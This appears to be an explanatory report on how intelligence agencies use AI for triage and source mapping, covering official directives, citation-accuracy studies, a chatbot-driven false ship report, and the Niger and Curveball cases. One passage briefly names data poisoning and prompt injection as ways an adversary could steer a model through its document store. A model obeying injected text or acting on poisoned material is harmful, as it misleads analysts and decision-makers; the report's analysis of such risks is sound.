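# Governing AI triage and source mapping of classified and adversarial intelligence

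## What are AI triage and source mapping, and where are agencies using them?

Intelligence agencies collect far more than their analysts can read, and in recent years they have begun using artificial intelligence for some of the reading, sorting and drafting. Triage means sorting incoming reports or draft products by relevance, urgency and credibility. Because nobody can read everything, triage also determines what goes unread. Source mapping means recording which reports, and ultimately which original sources, each claim in an intelligence product rests on. Clerks and analysts did both jobs long before computers, using distribution lists and footnotes. Software now does them faster and on far more material. Much of that material is secret, some of it contradicts the rest, and an adversary may have written some of it to deceive.

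### From one agent's report to a finished product

*AI and Expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as delegation. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so an agency does the sensing for her by recruiting people with access, photographing missile sites or intercepting messages. The agency then does the sense-making for her too.

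Suppose a clerk in a foreign defence ministry tells his case officer, the CIA officer who recruited him, that a missile unit will move to the coast in May. The case officer's write-up is a raw report, a single item of collected information that no one has analysed yet. An intercepted phone call would also count as one. The write-up gives the date, what the clerk claims to know, and a description of him vague enough to protect him. It may also include the results of source grading, which rates the reliability of the source and the credibility of what he says, usually on two separate scales. These details begin the report's provenance, the record of where it came from, who handled it and what they changed.

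The clerk's report joins a queue with thousands of others, which AI may rank. In GovCIO's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis*, a researcher at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, described a very large pile of documents, some containing important things and others completely irrelevant. If the program ranks the clerk's report near the bottom, analysts may never open it. A tired human sorter could make the same mistake, but a program is apt to repeat it on every report of the same kind.

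Suppose AI triage gives a high rank to a clerk's report that a missile unit will move in May. The analyst who covers the missile force reads it alongside a satellite photograph of roadworks on the coast and an allied service's report that also predicts a move in May. AI may translate and summarise this material for her. But the allied service may be talking to the same clerk. This would be circular reporting, in which information from one original source arrives through several channels and is mistaken for independent confirmation. It is easy to miss in a summary, where "two services report a move" would be true but badly misleading. The clerk may also be a controlled source, someone an adversary directs to pass chosen information, whether or not he knows it.

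She writes that the unit will probably move by the end of May. AI may suggest the wording, attach the citations and check the draft against the agency's writing rules. After editors and reviewers go through it, the sentence appears in a finished product, an analytic assessment for decision-makers that draws on many raw reports. The policymaker sees one sentence and a note number. The source mapping determines whether anyone can trace that number back to one clerk and notice that he is the source behind two of the reports.

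### What the software does

The AI in most of the recent announcements is a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what text comes next. It answers a question by generating a likely continuation, a fragment at a time. This procedure doesn't check the answer against the facts, so a false statement, usually called a "hallucination", can sound as assured as a true one. The procedure also keeps no record of which training texts lie behind a given sentence, so a model on its own is useless for source mapping.

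The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model first fetches documents and then writes an answer from them. In a typical system, software splits every report in a store into passages and converts each passage into a long list of numbers, with passages on similar subjects getting similar numbers. It converts the analyst's question in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and gives them to the model along with the question. The model writes its answer and adds tags that point to particular passages, which the analyst can open.

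This design affects both triage and source mapping. Each retrieval is a small act of triage that the analyst does not see, because a passage the search did not fetch cannot shape the answer. Where the model writes the source tags, they are generated text like the rest, so somebody still has to check that the passage supports the sentence. An adversary can also use the document store to influence the model. Poisoning means planting material in training data or a document store so that a model's later output changes. Prompt injection is text inside a document that a model treats as an instruction instead of as evidence.

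Secrecy complicates retrieval. The US government sorts secrets into three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to the damage that disclosure could do. A Top Secret clearance does not give access to every Top Secret file, because some information is held in compartments that only named people can access. The clerk's real name would be in one. Another marking, originator control, lets the agency that produced information decide who else may receive or reuse it. An analyst at another agency may have read the clerk's report and still need the CIA's permission to use it in an intelligence product. A retrieval system that follows these rules will retrieve different passages for people with different access, so two analysts who type the same question can get different answers.

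None of these markings shows whether the information is true. If a trusted agent passes on an adversary's lie, the lie gets the same Top Secret stamp as a fact. An integrity label would help by recording how far the data's content can be trusted, separately from how secret it is.

### What a finished product has to show

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, has set the standard for finished intelligence products in two directives. *Analytic Standards* (2015), or Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, governs the analysis, and *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, or ICD 206, governs the citations. ODNI says the director reapproved ICD 203 in June 2023. Both directives were still on ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, in April 2026. Neither directive mentions AI. Rules specific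 to AI are in a separate directive, ICD 505, and in bills that Congress has yet to pass.

Under ICD 203 analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine standards of tradecraft, the profession's word for its working methods. Analysts have to:

- describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods
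- express and explain uncertainty
- keep underlying information apart from assumptions and judgments
- analyse alternatives
- show relevance to the customer
- argue clearly and logically
- explain how a judgment has changed, or that it has not
- judge accurately
- use visual material where it helps

ODNI's standard on sources lists factors including a source's access, motivation, possible bias and expertise, the age of the information, whether anyone has validated the source, and "possible denial and deception", meaning that an adversary may have hidden or staged what the source saw.

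In the missile example, "A ministry employee reports that the unit will move in May" is underlying information. "The unit will probably move" is a judgment, a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions. One assumption is that the ministry has not changed its plans since the employee saw them. If the argument depends on that assumption, the analyst has to state it and explain how the judgment would change if it proved wrong. ODNI also defines the terms for likelihood. "Likely" or "probable" means 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" means 80 to 95 and "almost certain" means 95 to 99. An analyst's confidence in the basis for a judgment is separate from the likelihood, and a product may not state both in the same sentence.

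To make sources traceable, ICD 206 requires an analyst to add a numbered endnote each time the text cites a source directly, and each time a specific judgment, estimate or confidence level depends on one. The endnote should point to "the most original source" that presents the information in a usable form. It gives the originator, the date, the classification and an unambiguous identifier so that a reader can find the document. A source descriptor, a short account of what affects the source's quality, goes in the text or in the note. For secret sources, the analyst must take the descriptor from the source document, and if she changes it substantially, she must show the change and explain it. ODNI strongly encourages, but does not require, a summary statement that covers the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole, which of them matter most to the key judgments, and which meaningfully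 corroborate or contradict each other. In the missile example, a reader would most naturally learn from this optional statement that two reports come from one clerk.

The directive allows less sourcing where secrecy requires it. An agency may omit details from an endnote if they would make the note more highly classified than the main text, provided that an authorised reader can still find the source. It removes all sourcing from versions for public release. Many products also have a tearline, a version at a lower classification for wider circulation; ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) calls for the lowest level that still protects the sources. In a crisis, an agency may issue the product first and supply full sourcing within 30 days.

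ICD 206 also binds only the types of analytic product that agencies designate in consultation with ODNI, so it doesn't cover raw reports or the ranking that decides who reads them. Every year ODNI evaluates hundreds of finished products and reports the results to Congress, but an evaluator who starts from the finished product has little chance of noticing a report that triage buried.

### What officials have announced

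Most of what the public knows about how the agencies use AI comes from their own leaders. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* covers an April 9, 2026 speech by Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director. Ellis said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He said that in coming years AI "coworkers" inside the CIA's analytic software will help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and "compare drafts against tradecraft standards". They will also triage material and flag trends for people to review. Ellis said they would not do the analysts' thinking, but he expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out chains of tasks with little supervision.

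Other outlets put the milestone more strongly. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described a report with no human involvement and gave a two-year timeline for the co-workers. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which relays Politico, called the report "fully autonomous". Defense One's wording supports only the weaker claim that AI generated it. The difference matters because officers may have checked an AI-generated draft line by line before release, and none of the three accounts gives the report's subject, its sources or the name of anyone who reviewed it. The figure of 300 counts projects, including translation and data processing, and does not show how many analysts rely on any of them.

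Under the plan to check drafts against tradecraft standards, a program could verify some standards more fully than others. From the draft alone, it could check whether "likely" comes from the approved list, whether a sentence mixes confidence with likelihood, and whether each judgment has an endnote. To check whether the descriptor of the clerk matches the one in the raw report, or whether a more original source exists, it would also need the underlying reports and permission to open them. A draft can meet every standard of form and still rest on a controlled source.

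The CIA has not settled how analysts should cite machine output. In a 2026 opinion piece, The Cipher Brief reports Ellis as saying that analysts are experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite what AI gives them. The piece lists open questions, including what level of confidence should accompany a machine-generated insight and how to tell machine synthesis from human judgment. It also describes OSIRIS, a CIA platform on which language models summarise publicly available material and a chatbot takes analysts' questions. Citing machine output is easier there because the sources are open.

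Intelligence agencies are under pressure from above to adopt AI quickly. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered them to buy AI faster and work more with commercial suppliers. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, declined to wait for a risk-free approach, which he said does not exist, and that the agency would take "smart risks" and correct course as it went.

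The NSA's main interest in AI is triage. According to The Cipher Brief, the agency's Human Language Technology programme provides automatic speaker identification and translation in more than 90 languages, which lets analysts sort millions of intercepted communications and focus only on the relevant ones. In September 2026 the agency's cybersecurity chief said that AI would do tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). That forecast is about speed, and a system that sorts faster will not necessarily miss fewer important reports.

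ExecutiveGov quotes the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, as saying that the models' output will always require a human to "double-, triple-check" it. The rest of his sentence is about complete compliance with the law, and GovCIO's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* also describes the final human approval as a check on laws and regulations. Neither account describes a check for ranking errors, although an NSA system could rank the wrong call first while obeying every rule on whose calls it may process.

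The boldest claim about finished work comes from a contributor's opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. In a passage on the analysis of satellite pictures and maps, it states that some AI-generated products now reach senior policymakers "with minimal human involvement", but it names no product and cites no document. The claim is still plausible, because imagery is plentiful and analysts can often check a count of vehicles against the picture. *Geospatial-intelligence agency aims for more AI resources in 2025* (Albon, 2025) reported in March 2025 that the priorities of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which does this kind of analysis, included more computing power for AI and more trust in AI among its own staff. The agency evidently did not think its staff trusted AI enough yet.

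Commercial models are meanwhile moving towards the most secret networks. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* relays a Politico story, citing three people familiar with the effort, about a joint task force of the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's cyber arm. The task force is meant to assess how both organisations can safely run Silicon Valley companies' models on their most highly classified systems.

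### What has come out without the agencies' help

The best-known case of AI in a classified workflow became public through unnamed sources in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). In spring 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, its forces shared a report alleging that a Chinese ship in the Middle East had parts for a nuclear weapons programme on board. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, which draws on the CNN story, troops were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the intelligence more closely. They found that a Special Operations Command analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The analyst had then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.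 One source called the report "entirely false".

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first, because a chatbot's guess that is recognizable as a guess on an analyst's screen looks like reporting once it is in the standard format. Readers were then exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and may not have known that a machine had produced what they were reading.

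It is unclear whether the analyst or the chatbot combined the secret and open material. The Indian Express reports that the analyst fed the chatbot a mixture of secret intercepts and open material, including details from the ship's manifest. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* describes the chatbot itself combining open sources with intercepts in government holdings. CNN could not establish whether the tool was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If he is right, unclassified tests of commercial models provide some evidence about the tools on secret networks, but much less about how those tools handle secret or deceptive documents.

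CNN spoke to four people familiar with the episode, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. The later articles repeat CNN's account, so their agreement is circular reporting and adds no evidence. One source said that similar hallucinations had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence community, but did not say how many. The Defense Department has said that more than 1.3 million of its personnel used GenAI.mil, its generative AI service, within five months, according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*. One known near-disaster among tens of millions of prompts is not enough to calculate an error rate. But if the sources are telling the truth, the episode shows that a false AI-generated claim can get from one analyst's query to an armed operation before anyone checks it against the evidence.

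### A test for reliable governance

Officials' promises and a leaked near-miss cannot settle whether agencies can govern these systems reliably. The word needs a meaning first. Governance of AI triage and source mapping is reliable if it meets four conditions:

1. People with the right clearances can trace each claim to the reports and original sources behind it.
2. The agency knows the error rates for the conditions of use: how often triage buries a report that mattered and how often a citation fails to support its sentence, on material as secret, contradictory and deceptive as the real thing.
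3. Analysts, reviewers and recipients can challenge an output and see the grounds for it.
4. Someone has the power to enforce a correction, which includes reaching the people who have already read the mistake.

Outsiders can say least about the error rates, because most public measurements of such systems come from unclassified tests.

AI triage should be compared with unaided human work, which also misses information. In late February 2026, a US missile hit an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 150 people. Some people suspected AI, but the sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed people. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found the military had missed an intelligence analyst's note and that its systems did not exchange data. The military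 was using AI at scale to select targets in the same war, so the case is not a clean example of unaided work. Still, the information existed and did not reach the people who needed it, which is a failure of triage. To be worth using, an AI system has to miss fewer such notes than the people and databases it replaces, and the agency has to be able to show that it does.

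## Can an AI system trace a claim to its original source?

Present evidence suggests that an AI system can trace a claim only part of the way to its original source. Software can find a passage that seems to support a claim, although in published tests it often picks one that doesn't. Finding the person who first supplied the information is harder, because the passage usually doesn't identify them.

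### The steps from a sentence to a source

Suppose a draft on the missile unit contains the sentence "The unit will move to the coast in May, and an allied service has confirmed this." A source-mapping program would go through roughly six steps:

1. Split the sentence into claims that could be true or false separately. Here there are at least three: the destination, the month and the allied confirmation.
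2. Restore the context that each claim loses in the split. "The unit" has to become the name of a particular missile unit, and "May" needs a year.
3. Retrieve passages from the document store that might bear on each claim.
4. Test whether each passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers call this an entailment test. A passage entails a claim if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim.
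5. Attach a citation to the passage that passed, preferably to the exact words and not to the whole document.
6. Follow the cited document back to its own sources, and repeat until the trail reaches someone who saw or heard the thing, or runs out.

Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, has built a prototype that covers the first five steps. *Automated Attribution to Identified Sources (AAIS)* (Abbott, Chinta and Steinmetz, 2024) describes it as a tool for analysts who work on nuclear proliferation. The analyst selects a statement in an AI's answer, and the program searches a set of documents for passages that confirm or refute it, then links to the exact words. It looks for both kinds of passage to counter confirmation bias.

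The prototype splits up documents as well as claims, using a language model to break each document into single facts. It stores each fact with a direct quotation, a restatement that makes sense on its own, the date, the source and a list of 384 numbers used for searching. For example, one news story about food poisoning contained the sentence "One of those people died", which is unclear out of context. The stored restatement adds that the death was in Canada and was caused by an E. coli outbreak.

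A model wrote that restatement, so it can be wrong. If the model picks the wrong outbreak, every later test compares the claim with a fact that is not in the source. Abbott and colleagues keep the quotation beside the restatement, so an analyst has a chance to notice the error. They also instruct the model to leave out tone and style. That is probably harmless with a news story, but in an agent's report it could erase the difference between "will move" and "may move if the road is ready".

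Splitting also makes some entailment tests harder. Abbott and colleagues give the example of the three *Lord of the Rings* films, whose running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes entail a total of 558. If the program stores each time as a separate fact, no single fact entails the total. Many judgments in a finished product also draw on several pieces of information. No single passage in the store contains the judgment that the unit will probably move, because the analyst combined several reports and an assumption to reach it. An entailment test therefore suits the underlying information in a product much better than the judgments.

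In a first trial on a small set of documents, the prototype found 20 of the 28 passages that people had marked as confirming a claim and 8 of the 12 they had marked as refuting one. It never confused the two, and it cited only passages that people had marked. But it missed a third of the refutations, which is a concern because an analyst who sees several confirmations and no refutation will assume that nobody disputes the claim. The rates are rough because the trial had only 40 marked passages, and Abbott and colleagues don't break the misses down by cause.

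The prototype's labels would also need work before an intelligence agency could use them. A claim counts as "unsupported" if no document addresses it, but also if the documents disagree with both the claim and each other. An analyst would respond very differently to these two cases. The program also records the "proximate" source, which in the food-poisoning example is a CNN web page, not whoever told CNN.

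### A citation can support a claim that came from somewhere else

Suppose a model drafts "the unit will move in May" from the allied service's report but cites the clerk's report. The clerk's report contains the same prediction, so the citation would pass an entailment test. But if the allied service later withdraws its report, the CIA will search for products that relied on it and miss this one. A reader checking the claim only needs the cited report to support it, but an agency recalling a bad report needs to know which report the model actually relied on.

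It is difficult to be sure that an AI system's answer rests only on the documents it retrieved, partly because a language model also carries information from its training (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *DeepTRACE*).

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked more closely at how information passes through a system. They studied three open-source "deep research" systems, in which several AI agents search the web, pass notes to one another and assemble a long report with citations. The researchers took sentences that an agent had written, collected everything the agent had received as input, and used another model to find the parts that supported each sentence. They sorted the errors into four types:

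- nothing in the input fully supported the sentence
- the sentence depended on input that had no citation
- the sentence had good cited input behind it but carried no citation
- the sentence carried some of the citations it needed but not all

In one of the systems, the final report sometimes cited the ID numbers of another agent's notes instead of the original documents. An intelligence product with that fault would send its reader to a colleague's summary rather than to the most original source, which ICD 206 calls for.

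The method still infers reliance from matching text, so it finds input that could have produced the sentence but may not have. A more direct test would delete the cited passage and run the system again. If the claim disappears, the model probably relied on the passage. If the claim remains, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have drawn on another report with the same content or on its training. Agencies could more easily log every passage that enters the model's input. A log would show which documents the model could have used for an answer, but not which ones it used.

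### How often the citations are right

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the purpose. It cites SourceCheckup, a test of medical answers in which the sources did not always fully support the answer, even when the links worked and the model had retrieved documents first.

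Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, found the same gap on a wider range of subjects. They gave 130 research questions to 14 language models with web search, extracted the citations, fetched each cited page and had another model judge whether the page supported the claim. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic. But the share of citations whose page supported the claim ranged from 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. So a reviewer who opens a citation and finds a relevant page still knows very little about whether the claim is right.

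More searching made this worse. Onweller and colleagues varied the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) for two of the models. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score fell from 78.6% to 16.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 57.9%. The links and topics stayed good throughout. The starting figures are probably imprecise, since two searches yield few citations to score. The scoring may also be too strict, because a citation at the end of a passage counted for all the uncited sentences before it. Still, the decline is large, and it matters for intelligence work because the agencies want AI to cover more material than people can.

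Results also depend heavily on what researchers measure. In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public search and research systems. They measured citation accuracy, the share of citations whose source supports the sentence, which ranged from 31.4% for GPT-5 with ordinary web search to 79.1% for GPT-5 in its deep research mode. (Gemini's figure is 50.3% in their table and 40.3% in their text, so the decimals deserve little weight.) They also measured the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports. YouChat's research mode had a citation accuracy of 72.3%, yet 74.6% of its relevant statements had no support in any source it listed. Such a system could satisfy a policy that demands "accurate citations".

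All of these studies used a model as the judge, and these judges are imperfect. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between their judge and people on 100 checks. Hirsch and colleagues' automatic labels matched the human ones on 76% of 50 sentences.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC used journalists as judges instead. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages assessed answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They reported that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was the most common cause, with significant problems in 31% of answers. Gemini accounted for much of this, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants. The assistants do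 show signs of improvement. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the share of answers about BBC news with significant problems fell from 51% in the BBC's earlier study to 37% in the new one.

Some published scores are much better. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) is a set of 100 doctoral-level research tasks that includes a citation test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports scores on it ranging from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Hirsch and colleagues found lower scores on 20 tasks from the same benchmark. They measured what share of the claims that needed a citation had one that supported them, and the three systems scored 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1%. An agency can't use any of these figures as its own error rate. It would have to test its own system on its own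 documents and count missing citations as well as wrong ones.

Hirsch and colleagues also identified where in the system the errors began. In AI-Q, the best of the three, agents that pulled an extract from a single document made mistakes in 3.8% of cases, while agents that combined several documents into notes made mistakes in 70.8% of their sentences. Of the errors in the final report, 84.7% began with the agent that assembled it. About 30% of that agent's errors were unsupported claims, and the rest were citation faults.

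The share of properly supported claims rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on a larger set of 50 tasks when the researchers replaced the notes with the original extracts. A one-line instruction not to use uncited information achieved almost the same result. These gains are not much bigger than the standard errors of 3 to 4 points on each figure, but their direction makes sense because every summary of a summary is another chance to lose the source. This suggests keeping the original wording through the last step of drafting intelligence reports.

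None of these tests used classified material. Onweller and colleagues explicitly excluded systems that cite an organisation's internal documents, which are mostly what an intelligence agency would have. A closed document store has no dead links or paywalls, so an agency's system might do better than a web search. But raw reports are often terse and omit details to protect the source, which leaves less context to restore. Models released since these tests may also score higher.

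There is little evidence from settings closer to intelligence work. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies and found only one intelligence system for which anyone had measured the rate of invented content from start to finish. The rate was 4%, under conditions they call favourable and impossible to reproduce.

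An earlier project, *SMARTBOOK* (Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023), produced reports on events such as the war in Ukraine from news articles and linked each claim to its article. Ten analysts with government and military experience helped to design it, and they wanted to be able to trace the data. When an expert analyst edited the drafts, they removed less than 2.5% of the text and mostly added evidence.

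IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, has a programme called REASON to develop software that comments on an analyst's draft, suggests further evidence and points out weak reasoning. There seem to be no public results to compare with the scores above.

### When several reports have one source

None of these tests covers the sixth step, tracing each document's information to its source. The best-known failure at this step predates language models. In October 2001 the CIA circulated a report from a foreign intelligence service that Niger planned to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. Two more reports from the same service followed in early 2002, one of which included what was supposedly the text of the agreement. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome copies of the documents themselves. In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency,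 the UN's nuclear watchdog, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. One letter carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left the post more than ten years before the letter's date.

The US Senate Intelligence Committee set out most of this chronology in its 2004 report on prewar intelligence. The committee added that Washington learned only in March 2003 that a French assessment supporting the same claim had relied on the same documents. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that, in the CIA's later view, the foreign service's reports had also relied on the forgeries. At the start of 2003, an analyst could therefore have cited three CIA reports, a French assessment and a set of documents, all of which traced back to one packet of forgeries.

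A source-mapping program could have completed the first five steps on this material without error. Each item supported the claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger, so every citation would have been accurate. The most obvious evidence of forgery, such as the signature, was in the letters themselves and would not appear in a summary.

Britain's similar claim about Africa, which President Bush repeated in January 2003, is harder to trace. Britain said it had other evidence. Lord Butler's 2004 review for the British government accepted this, and noted that Britain did not have the forged documents when it made its assessment. Much of the other evidence is still secret, so outsiders can't check whether its origins were separate. Compartments can also prevent an agency's own analysts from checking this.

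Three reports support a claim much more strongly if they have separate origins than if they repeat one source. Suppose an analyst gives a claim a 20% chance of being true before any reports arrive, which is odds of 1 to 4, and each report is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Each independent report multiplies the odds by four, so three raise them to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If all three repeat one source, the analyst can multiply only once, which gives odds of 1 to 1, or 50%. In ODNI's vocabulary, 94% is "very likely", while 50% falls short of "likely". The text of the three reports, and every citation to them, could be identical in both cases.

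Software can find copies of a news story that a hundred websites have reprinted by comparing their wording, but this method can't establish in general whether reports share a source. Two agents who independently watch the same convoy will describe the same trucks on the same road, and a standard reporting format makes their accounts look even more alike. Reports from a single source can also look different. The clerk may tell the CIA about the move in March and an allied service about it in April, in another language and with different details. Two officers write up what he said in their own words, and someone translates and shortens the allied version before sharing it. The numbers that a retrieval system uses to compare passages don't solve the problem either, since they mostly capture what a passage is about.

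Measures of redundancy also fail to distinguish copies from independent confirmation. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues calculate the smallest set of an answer's sources that supports the same claims as the full set, and they count the rest as unnecessary. If three reports support one claim, two of them count as unnecessary, even if they are valuable independent confirmation.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of a common source than shared wording is. If two reports misspell the unit's name in the same odd way, they probably come from the same source. Scholars use the same reasoning to work out which medieval manuscripts were copied from which. But translators and editors correct many such mistakes, so two reports without any shared mistakes could still come from one clerk. A record of who told whom, such as an identifier for the clerk that both services attach to their reports, would show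 whether they did. It would not show whether an adversary had given two different people the same story.

An analyst who can't tell whether the reports share a source has to account for that doubt in her estimate, and even a small doubt has a large effect. Suppose a source would report the move 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not, which keeps the ratio at four to one. If there is a one-in-ten chance that all three reports repeat a single source, the probability of the move falls from 94% to 83%. If the chance is one in two, it falls to 61%. The drop is steep because copying is usually the likelier explanation when three reports agree on something false. Three independent sources would all make the same mistake less than 1% of the time, while one source repeated in all three reports would make it 20% of the time.

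## What does secrecy hide from the system and from its reviewers?

Anyone who knows the clerk's name can easily tell whether three reports about the missile unit all come from him. Almost nobody knows it, and the agency wants to keep it that way because each additional person who can look him up might betray him. Protecting a source therefore limits how many people can trace claims back to that source.

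Agencies deal with this conflict by passing on less information about the source at each stage. The case officer knows the clerk's name, his job, his debts and whether he was drunk at the last meeting. The analyst sees the raw report and a descriptor such as "a ministry employee with indirect access". The policymaker may see only "a reliable source". An AI system used by the analyst normally gets the same information as the analyst, and so does anyone who reviews its output.

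### Curveball

The presidential commission that reported in 2005 on the intelligence about Iraq's weapons described a case in which this arrangement failed badly. An Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. The commission did not name the foreign service that handled him, but the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* identifies it as Germany's. The Germans questioned him and passed the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the part of the Defense Intelligence Agency that collects intelligence from human sources. The Defense HUMINT Service sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

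The Germans would not let the Americans question Curveball. They said he would refuse to speak to Americans and that he spoke no English. When an American officer met him once, in May 2000, to help determine whether he had been exposed to a biological agent, Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover. Defense HUMINT never tried to check his story. Its officials told the commission that they were only a conduit and that validating the source was the analysts' job. But the analysts had no access to him either. They could judge whether his account was consistent and technically plausible, and they decided it was.

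In October 2002 the US agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment for senior officials, which judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. It attributed the claim about mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources". Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on the subject, and three other people had supplied one each. Defense HUMINT had already issued a notice that one of those three was a fabricator. The estimate called Curveball "credible", which apparently meant that his account was technically plausible, but a lay reader would have taken it to mean that he was reliable.

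Some CIA officers had serious doubts about Curveball. At a meeting in December 2002, one of them argued that nobody had properly vetted him and that the agency should not rely on him. A weapons analyst replied that Curveball's reports were detailed, technically accurate and corroborated. The official who had called the meeting wrote a summary the next day that played down the doubts. The commission observed that criticism of Curveball became less pointed when people put it in writing and as it rose through the CIA. It found no evidence that the agency's leaders passed the doubts to Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who presented Curveball's claims to the UN Security Council in February 2003. The CIA questioned Curveball in March 2004 and concluded that he had made the story up.

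### What an AI reviewer could have found

Suppose the agencies had owned a good language model in 2002 and had given it a draft of the estimate, the reports behind it and the source descriptors. Some of the warning signs would have been within its reach and others would not:

| Warning sign | Where the information was | Could the AI reviewer have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| One man supplied about 100 reports and the others one each | In the reports | Yes, if the descriptors identified him consistently |
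| US officers could not question him | Known to collectors and analysts | Only if the descriptor mentioned it |
| Another source was a known fabricator | In a separate notice that nobody had attached to his report | Only with the notice and a way to match it to him |
| A wall blocked the route that he said the mobile plants took | In satellite imagery | Only with the imagery |
| The Germans had called him "out of control" and could not find him | In operational messages that the CIA did not share with outside analysts | No |
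| A German representative feared that he was a fabricator | In a conversation over lunch in autumn 2002 | No |
| He was abroad when the fatal accident he claimed to have witnessed supposedly happened | In travel records that the CIA obtained after the invasion | No |

An AI reviewer's most useful finding would have been the count of reports. It could have objected to "multiple sensitive sources" and proposed a sentence admitting that the judgment rested almost entirely on one man. The commission criticised the estimate for not telling its readers this. But the reviewer could not have established that the man was lying. The detail and consistency of his reports had persuaded the analysts, and a model judging him from the same text might well have reached the same conclusion.

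Finding a contradiction would not have been enough either. Two foreign services had pointed out the wall in 2001, but American analysts set the discrepancy aside and speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary structure to fool the satellites. If a machine had flagged the same discrepancy, its users would already have had an explanation they believed.

One remedy is to give the AI system access to material the analyst can't see. With the CIA's operational messages, it could have flagged that the handlers were having trouble with this source. But a warning based on restricted messages may itself be restricted, and some of the people who need it may not be cleared to read it.

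### How secret is an AI's answer?

ICD 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires each agency's chief AI officer to decide whether an AI that has handled classified data has the "reasonable potential" to disclose or reproduce it. If it does, its output takes the highest classification and the most restrictive control markings of all that data, though staff may mark a particular output differently if established classification guidance warrants it. If it doesn't, its output is classified the same way as comparable work done without AI. A June 2026 memorandum rescinded one of the presidential documents that ICD 505 cites, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, but the classification rule doesn't refer to that document.

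The default covers all the data the AI has been exposed to, whether or not a particular answer draws on it. If the system has handled a Top Secret intercept, a report under originator control and a file closed to foreigners, an analyst might then ask it to translate a newspaper article about roadworks on the coast. By default, the translation would be Top Secret, closed to foreigners and subject to the originator's permission. Under the same default, the allied service that reported on the missile unit could not receive a summary of its own report.

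The exception allows a person to correct such results, but only by finding the relevant guidance and applying it to each output. An analyst in a hurry will probably leave the high marking in place, since analysts aren't punished for over-protecting a translation. The rule also shrinks the pool of reviewers. A specialist on road construction who holds only a Secret clearance cannot check a Top Secret answer, even if every fact in it came from a newspaper.

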